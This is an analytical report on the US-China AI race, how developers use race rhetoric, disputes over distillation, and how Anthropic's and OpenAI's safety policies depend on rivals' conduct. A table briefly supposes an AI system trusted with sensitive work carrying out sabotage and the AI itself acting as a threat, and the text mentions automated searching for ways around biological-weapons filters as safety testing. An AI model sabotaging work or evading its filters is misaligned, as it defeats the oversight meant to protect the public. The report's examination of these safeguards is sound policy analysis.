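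OpenAI's proposal is also hard to reconcile with its mission. Lehane closed by describing AI "that benefits everyone", but he had proposed a bottom tier of countries that could not have access to "democratic AI systems". That tier included China, where about a sixth of humanity lives. OpenAI could reply that AI under an authoritarian government would harm people there more than losing ChatGPT would. That may be right, but it turns a mission to benefit humanity into a mission to make one side win, and it relies on a prediction about how the winner will behave.

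### Altman's two appearances in the Senate

Sam Altman endorsed licensing for some powerful models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 titled "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). He also warned against ill-considered rules that would leave American AI "slowed down" (Fortune, 2025). When the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked whether America was still ahead, Altman said yes, but that China was not far behind (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

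In his written testimony, Altman (2025) told the same senators that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be" and repeated its mission to benefit all of humanity. But Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that Altman urged a hands-off approach to regulation, as did the executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave who also testified.

Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons. DeepSeek had shown that Chinese developers were closer than many Americans thought, and he may have concluded that officials could not assess models quickly enough. But Tech Brew points out that the party in power had also changed, and the new one wanted to hear about beating China. China being close behind is also not, by itself, a reason to oppose licensing. A two-week approval would use up little of a six-month lead but most of a three-week one, so anyone making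 this argument needs to estimate both the delay and the lead.

### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei has made the most developed argument that it matters which country leads. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes the main steps from two of his essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he hoped that democracies would gain the economic and military strength to resist autocracies and might turn their superiority in AI into "a durable advantage". He called the optimistic result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail".

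A short lead could become a long one if AI takes over AI research, because the country with the best models would then improve them fastest. Improving and running the models takes enormous numbers of chips, which is why Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) calls export controls essential. When Amodei spoke at Davos about working things out with Demis Hassabis, he assumed that America had stopped selling such chips to China.

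Amadori and colleagues class such statements as examples of the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. They also quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic was making the same argument about companies that Amodei makes about countries. If he is right that a short lead can become permanent, Anthropic's American rivals have as much reason to fear its lead as America has to fear a Chinese one.

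Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not treat China as a reason to avoid regulation. When the House voted in May 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Amodei opposed the measure in The New York Times, and it never became law. After the administration published its Action Plan that July, Anthropic praised much of it but asked for strict export controls and transparency standards.

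### What Chinese developers say about themselves

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave an interview to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024, six months before R1 made the company famous. He said the company's goal was AGI, and that its problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips and had never been money. He thought the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and original work, and he wanted Chinese companies to stop following and start contributing.

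Alibaba is at least as ambitious. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. At its cloud conference that September, he said AGI was only a starting point and the eventual goal was superintelligence.

When Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, the risks it had to disclose in its prospectus included a political one. A year earlier, the US Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying it without a licence. The department said Z.ai's research helped to modernise China's military, which the company disputed. Such a filing describes the United States as a threat to supplies, much as American submissions describe China as a threat to leadership.

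Chinese developers were also modest about their position. At a conference in Beijing that month, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap with America might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, saw at most a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American laboratories within three to five years. He said that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Altman was more generous a few weeks later, calling Chinese technology companies' progress "remarkable" and saying some were "near the frontier" (eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026)).

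Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, sounded the least interested in its rivals. When a Reddit user asked its staff in November 2025 why OpenAI was spending so much, they said they had no idea and that Moonshot had its own way and pace.

These statements are no more neutral than the American ones. A Chinese developer that boasts of overtaking America risks tighter export controls, while one that complains about chips may get help from Beijing. Chinese executives must also be careful about contradicting their government. Still, Liang's complaint about chips is useful evidence for Amodei because it came from a competitor that the controls were meant to hold back.

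### Is China racing to AGI?

The statements by Liang and Wu show that some leading Chinese companies want AGI. OpenAI's claim was about the Communist Party, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Lehane's date of 2030 matches a target in China's 2017 national plan, to become the world's main centre of AI innovation. That goal belongs to Beall's first race, because a country could meet it with excellent factories, robots and medical software without ever building AGI.

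Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He described a programme, stretching from chips to applications, that aimed to put AI to use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), in which philosophers and political scientists review published research and policy, reaches a similar conclusion. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They add that America has not acted as if it were committed to a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

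Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which compares the rhetoric of the race with the evidence for it. He concludes that the story that China is locked in a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes the claim that China is already acting on that possibility.

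Public behaviour can prove only so much, because a government with a secret programme would also say little about it. But such a programme would need vast numbers of chips and much of the country's best talent, and both are hard to hide. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. A state that expected to dominate the world by reaching AGI first would probably not let its best companies do this. Lehane saw these releases as a way to spread Chinese influence, which again fits the first race better than the second.

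American policy could affect whether China races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show why supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore always better for America if its choice doesn't affect China's. But suppose China would certainly race if America did, and would hold back with probability *q* if America held back. Racing is then worth 2 to America and restraint is worth 3*q*, so restraint is better when *q* is above two-thirds. The numbers are only illustrative, and two-thirds is a lot of confidence to have in a rival, but the example shows why someone who wants America to race has to argue that China will race whatever America does.

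### The dispute over distillation

American developers also attribute Chinese progress to copying through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies commonly distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use the technique to build competing products.

The accusations grew more specific over time. In March 2025 Lehane warned only that Chinese equipment and models could create a risk of intellectual property theft. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September 2026 three American security agencies were accusing six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names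 six Chinese AI firms*.

There is now fairly good evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models, but people disagree about how much they gained. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

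Anthropic's figures suggest that the importance of copying from rivals' models varies between companies. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 1 per cent of the total, and most of the rest to MiniMax. However, a model can learn a lot from a small number of well-chosen exchanges, and Anthropic could count only those it detected on its own service. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that its training data from the web probably contained some AI-written text. DeepSeek also published engineering methods that made training cheaper, which it could not have got by questioning a chatbot.

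A good test would compare two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with the outputs of American models and one without. Only the Chinese developers have the data to do this, and they have little reason to publish a result that would embarrass them.

How much of China's progress comes from distillation matters for the argument about racing, because American developers say both that China is about to overtake them and that it advances by copying them. To the extent that the second claim is true, the first is weaker, since a company that learns mainly from the leader's outputs can follow closely but will struggle to get ahead, and it has less to copy if the leader slows down. If distillation explains little of that progress, China can advance without American help, and the fear of being overtaken is more reasonable.

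### Would an American lead make AI safer?

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives the best theoretical support for this claim. In their model, a leader with a bigger margin can be more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a practical version of the argument in 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thought America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

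However, a country can have a long lead while its top company has a short one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American developer is six months ahead of the best Chinese one but only one month ahead of its nearest American rival. If it stops for three months to work on safety, America still leads China by at least three months, but the company falls two months behind its American rival, so it probably won't stop. American companies would need a common rule or an agreement to use the national lead for safety. In 2025 OpenAI asked for policies that would widen the lead and for relief from state rules that might have made companies use some of it for safety.

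How a country gets its lead also matters. Anthropic asked for both export controls and 50 gigawatts of power stations in the same document. Export controls can widen America's lead over China by slowing China without speeding up America, which leaves more time for safety research. Building the power stations widens the lead by speeding up America, which leaves less time.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in trying to reach AGI first: America might lose, the attempt might start a war, or everyone might lose control of the AI. War might start because a nuclear power could take great risks to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan. They also doubt two of Aschenbrenner's assumptions: that China would accept defeat peacefully, and that an American government with a monopoly would use it for safety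 rather than to dominate people at home. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

Supporters of keeping a lead can fairly answer some of these criticisms by arguing that an authoritarian government with superintelligence might be far worse than a flawed democracy with it. Rendall and colleagues agree that lasting totalitarian rule is a reasonable fear. Before criticising the race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out another argument for it, which is that if safety research needs frontier models, as Anthropic says, then slowing frontier development would slow that research too.

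The lead may also be too short to be worth much. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first and asks whether removing safety rules would serve it. He thinks this "Regulation Sacrifice" depends on three premises: that leads last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that speed brings a net gain in security. He disputes the first by citing a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If leads close that quickly, weakening a safety law for years to gain a few months would be a poor trade.

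His figure is strong evidence against a lasting lead under ordinary conditions, but it does not address Amodei's expectation that conditions will change once AI automates AI research. Abiri's argument about the second premise relies heavily on studies of environmental regulation, which generally found small effects on competitiveness. These studies are an imperfect guide to an industry that releases a new model every few months. He is more persuasive on the third premise, because a dangerous American model can harm Americans even if China has nothing comparable.

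### Whose interests does race talk serve?

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and grouped passages by theme. One theme was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies advance the country's values and interests by building AI. For example, an Nvidia executive told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead", and the head of a company that detects deepfakes warned them against copying China's state-driven regulation. Senators then used similar language.

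Leach shows that these ideas were present and that industry witnesses used them to argue for light regulation. Her method can't show how common the ideas were, because she presents representative passages rather than counts. It also can't show that the senators learned them from the witnesses. Leach gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so her statement that ten of the 16 came from industry may be unreliable.

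Politicians had their own reasons to talk this way. The administration asked for advice on how to keep America dominant, and companies replied in its language. Lehane began with a quotation from President Trump's order, and Google borrowed Vice President Vance's phrase about catching lightning in a bottle. The finished Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Abiri argues that each side has a use for the other's rhetoric, because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. That seems more likely than that companies invented the race and politicians simply believed them.

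The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China, so it gains from talk of an American lead but loses from export controls. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company buys chips rather than selling them, wrote in August 2026 in favour of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to Rendall and colleagues.

An outsider can learn about a company's motives by asking which requests it would drop if China suddenly fell ten years behind. OpenAI would still want protection from copyright suits and state laws, and Google would still want cheaper compliance for its cloud business. China makes those requests more persuasive but is not the reason for them. Anthropic would have much less reason to ask for controls on the H20 chip, but would presumably still want the government to test models. Its requests therefore depend more on its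 stated fears, although the controls would also handicap some of its competitors.

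## How do safety commitments depend on what rivals do?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say publicly when a rival's conduct can change their own precautions. OpenAI may relax safeguards it already requires if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic says it will keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do, but it promises to delay more powerful models only if it has a clear lead or if every close rival is also being careful. One careless company near the frontier could therefore free Anthropic from its promise to delay and give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards.

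### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic built its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, which were sets of safeguards against misuse and theft. More capable models needed higher levels. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for their level. The passage did not make this commitment conditional on what other companies did.

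Williams and Freund trace how a footnote in Anthropic's safety policy came to give the company more room to loosen its restrictions in response to rivals. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version of the policy, from October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. So the promise to pause already depended on what ordinary competitors did, though few readers seem to have noticed.

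Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the implied promise to pause and moved the dependence on rivals into the main text. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements for future models and could lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now begins with looser requirements and tightens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to require that future models have security strong enough to stop a state from stealing them, but now only recommends this to the industry as a whole. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

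Not all of the reasons Anthropic gave concern rivals. It had found its capability thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. These problems would give even a company with no competitors a good reason to rewrite its thresholds.

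The argument from competition depends on how hard the strictest safeguards are to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that had promised to pause until it had such security might have to pause for years while its rivals carried on. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the policy's higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

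### Kaplan's explanation

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with TIME. According to Futurism, he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn and said it was committed to doing as well as its competitors, or better, if all of them were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk.

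Kaplan openly admitted that Anthropic's commitments depend on what rivals do. But he described the case for carrying on as one in which others were going ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem", and the policy does not contain that limit. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by comparing itself with rivals, the policy requires it to explain the comparison, but not to show that the risk it adds is zero or even small.

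Chris Painter, of the non-profit evaluator METR, told TIME that the change showed Anthropic going into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and limiting risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed tripwires the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

### Anthropic's own plans and its advice to everyone

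For each dangerous capability, Anthropic now lists the precautions it plans to take whatever others do and those it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on December 2.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
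|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve existing safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to design new weapons | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument, even for well-funded teams |
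| Sabotage by an AI system trusted with sensitive work | Report on the system's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour, outside review | A strong argument covering users, thieves backed by leading states, insiders and the AI itself |

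The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it expects to do itself is widest for the most dangerous capability. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on known biological weapons, but for AI that can automate research, it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees". We would expect this pattern in a competitive industry, since the strictest precautions are the most burdensome and a company that adopts them alone would fall furthest behind its rivals.

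Even the plans in the middle column are not all firm promises. Many come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents the company calls public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of these goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters almost three months ahead of its target date. The company judged the system against what outside hackers found in its reward programmes between April and September. This shows that a goal can produce real work even when the company has not threatened to pause if it misses the goal. But Williams and Freund had warned that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and in this case it both chose the goal and judged the result.

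They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone. It could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or spending on the roadmap, or to getting the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. Neither commitment would have reduced its lead much.

### What Anthropic promises if rivals are careful, or far behind

The competitor clause is a one-page appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", in which Anthropic makes a different promise for each of three situations.

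Anthropic promises that if it is in the lead, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Being in the lead means that it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so. The promise expires when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so if CA23's prediction of a lead of less than a month is right, the delay would last a few weeks at most.

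Anthropic promises to match or exceed its close rivals' "overall risk reduction posture", and to delay as needed until it does, but only if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments for its safety. This condition is hard to meet. If there were four close rivals and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting this standard, the chance that all four met it would be only 41 per cent, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them. Anthropic does not specify whether it must match the most careful of these rivals or only the average.

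Anthropic's remaining promise, which pleased Williams and Freund, is to try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar. This applies to models of any capability, but Anthropic says it will not necessarily delay anything to keep the promise.

None of these promises requires a delay if a careless rival is close behind. They also do not require one when Anthropic is uncertain, because both promises to delay depend on having evidence. Rivals do not announce what they have built internally, and Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in. It could instead have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a careless rival was about to overtake it. Under that promise, a lack of information would have led it to delay.

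Since April 2026, Anthropic has also stated that it may pause in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The statement is useful, but Anthropic called it a clarification of a freedom it already had, and a company can pause without a policy that allows it.

### Has Anthropic reached the threshold?

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one, so if an ordinary year multiplies the effective computing power behind its models by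 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might continue without accelerating. But this means AI could be doing most of Anthropic's research without triggering either promise to delay.

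On November 10, 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the judgment in the filing was about what Anthropic expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. But the appendix also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so if the company expects such rapid progress, it should explain whether its promises about rivals now apply. In the filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

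The judgment was probably a close one. METR had reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, and calculated that the company's own figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the November decision. Anthropic kept METR from sharing some of them, and said its redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Competition therefore also gives developers a reason to withhold the evidence that would show whether a competitor clause applies.

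### OpenAI's clause

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, added a clause that lets the company adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

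Critics objected to the clause immediately, Fortune (2025) reported, but in some respects it is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps its normal requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, so the requirements stay in place when it is unsure. It also has to assess the added risk, a limit that Kaplan described but Anthropic left out. The clause is weaker in that OpenAI can use it to remove existing protections, whereas Anthropic's appendix governs only the protections it will add.

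OpenAI may soon replace the clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework because an unreleased model, Astra, had come close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Such a precaution can put a developer at a disadvantage, because a rival that skipped it could use the same computing power to build a better model.

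In September OpenAI was still applying the old framework. Its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model and said the rating required stronger safeguards, so OpenAI announced more protection in the framework's hardest test so far. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was working on rules for safety documentation that developers should complete before continuing certain training runs.

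Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's framework of the same month depended on rivals less directly. Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could make Meta's look less dangerous even if Meta changed nothing.

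The table compares the Anthropic and OpenAI clauses. Its fourth row covers a situation missing from Anthropic's appendix, in which the company goes ahead partly because its rivals are dangerous too.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | What the company must disclose | Precautions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | Its reasoning, in regular Risk Reports | A strong safety argument, with delays until the lead is gone |
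| Anthropic: careful rivals | Strong evidence that all close competitors can show their models are safe | Anthropic | Same | At least equal to those competitors, with delays as needed |
| Anthropic: a better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and affordable | Anthropic | Nothing specific | A significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |
| Anthropic: dangerous rivals | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on comparison with others | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; also the board and a trust if the comparison is a major reason | How rivals compare, how that affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to get regulation | Its own plans |
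| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, though its non-profit's safety committee can halt a release | That it is making an adjustment | More protective than the rival's, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |

The trust in the fourth row is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. Its approval is a useful check, but people within the company's own structure make every decision in the table.

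### A careless release, step by step

Suppose a rival releases a model that gives people with basic scientific training serious help in making a known biological weapon, and users learn to bypass its safeguards within days.

Anthropic has said it will maintain or improve its existing protections against this danger whatever other companies do. Its policy doesn't require a special public announcement, and the company could discuss the matter in its next Risk Report. It publishes these reports every three to six months.

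If a rival released a model that seemed dangerous, OpenAI could consider weakening its own filters. It would first have to confirm that the rival's model was as dangerous as it looked, and then estimate how much harm its own change would add. Imagine 100 people who would misuse such a model. If all of them could already use the rival's, weakening ChatGPT's filters would add very little danger. But if 10 of them would never have found or trusted the rival's model, OpenAI would have given 10 more people the means to do harm. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI could not assume that everyone dangerous had gone elsewhere. It would also have to tell the public about the change. And if the rival later fixed its model, OpenAI would have to tighten its filters again, or its own model would become the easier one to misuse.

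Suppose instead that the rival's model can automate AI research and the rival guards it poorly. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic is not alone in the lead and not all of its close competitors are careful. It can keep training and releasing its own highly capable models with the precautions it had planned. If it thinks the risk across the industry is high and cites the rival to justify its decision, it must publish the comparison and describe what it did to raise the alarm. OpenAI would go through the same four steps as before.

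In both cases a company compares the risk it adds with the risk that others already create. This reasoning can leave a danger in place across a whole industry, even when each company assesses its own added risk accurately. If two companies have weak filters, either can truthfully say that fixing its own would achieve little because attackers would switch to the other, but fixing both would achieve a great deal.

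OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than a careless rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards in response. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the rival's safeguards score 2 and every other company's score 8. If the other companies all had OpenAI's clause, they could drop to 3, but none could cite this rival to justify dropping to 1. The least careful company could therefore bring the others down almost to its own level without setting off an endless decline.

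### Is an honest condition better than a promise that will fail?

Williams and Freund disliked Version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and then use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that the risk it added was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third option. They also thought a pause had always been unlikely, so the public had lost less than it seemed.

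Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that companies do not know enough about future AI to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic had already regretted some of its choices. According to Williams and Freund, he also thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. Williams and Freund reply that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for rules that would solve it.

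Mowshowitz agrees that openly backing away from a promise is better than breaking it and being found out later, and he thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. But he objects that people had already relied on the promise when deciding whether to support or trust Anthropic.

There is quite good evidence that Anthropic staff presented the company's safety policy as a binding commitment. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy properly. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says Anthropic and its staff used the promises to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue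 for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate.

The most persuasive account comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy. He conceded that in 2023 and 2024 the company's text and its employees' statements had presented the commitments as firmer than they turned out to be. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement", including his own. He also accepted that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment, though he thought Anthropic's talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the claim about regulation, arguing that early voluntary commitments were meant to make later laws easier to pass. Nobody in this exchange identified a law that failed because legislators trusted Anthropic, so that part of the criticism remains conjecture.

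Thomas said that staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. Anthropic published two minor revisions of the old policy in that time. A company can reasonably discuss a change before deciding on it, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved this one only shortly before its release. But outsiders were relying on a promise that its makers already doubted, and Anthropic could have told them about those doubts.

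Habryka's conclusion reconciles much of the disagreement. He thinks the old policy was unworkable, given what Anthropic is trying to do, and that the company was right to abandon it. He also thinks people should hold Anthropic to account for breaking a promise, because otherwise promises would mean nothing. His view implies that Anthropic deserves some credit for candour but less trust the next time it says "committed". In an assurance game, rivals then have less reason to be careful themselves, because they can rely less on Anthropic's word.

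Mowshowitz also expects "you should see one of the other guys" to become an almost universal excuse, and thinks that endorsing the logic of the race will embolden those who want to go ahead regardless. Kaplan's promise to do as well as careful competitors does not reassure him, because a model is no less dangerous when other models are worse. He is right about the danger, but this does not answer Anthropic's claim that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would take the lead. The better reply is that a company can refuse to go below a fixed minimum and still make its further precautions conditional on what rivals do. Anthropic has done this for known biological weapons, which suggests it could do so for more of the dangers on its list.

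Mowshowitz also said that an extended pause by Anthropic, at an important cost to itself, would prove him wrong, and he promised to say so publicly if it happened. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, which is in tension with the argument that stopping alone would help nobody. But Kaplan was talking about training, and a company that stops releasing models can go on building them. By early December the pause was less than a week old, so it was not yet extended and its cost was not yet known.

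## What do developers tell investors, and can the law hold them to a mission?

When Anthropic offered shares to the public in late 2026, it told investors that advanced AI might endanger humanity and that its directors must balance profit against the public good. Delaware law lets those directors give up profit for safety, but it gives outsiders very little power to make them do so. Anthropic's founders and the trustees who choose much of its board hold most of the control.

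### What a prospectus can prove

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company if the document contains an untrue statement of an important fact or a misleading omission. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Congress protects some corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. A false claim in an S-1 can therefore expose a company to much greater liability than the same claim on a podcast.

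However, leaving out a danger is much riskier for a company than exaggerating one, so its lawyers list remote risks alongside likely ones. The risk section of Anthropic's filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). That length is better evidence of careful lawyers than of great danger. Aspirations are also weak evidence, because courts rarely treat phrases like "we strive to" as factual claims that could be false. The most useful passages are specific statements about the present that might discourage someone from buying shares.

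### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026, and amended it several times before its shares began trading on November 19. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern, and warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

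These warnings are startling, but they include no probabilities, so a reader could not tell from them alone whether Anthropic meant one chance in ten or one in a million. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to have a grand mission while sounding like a normal business.

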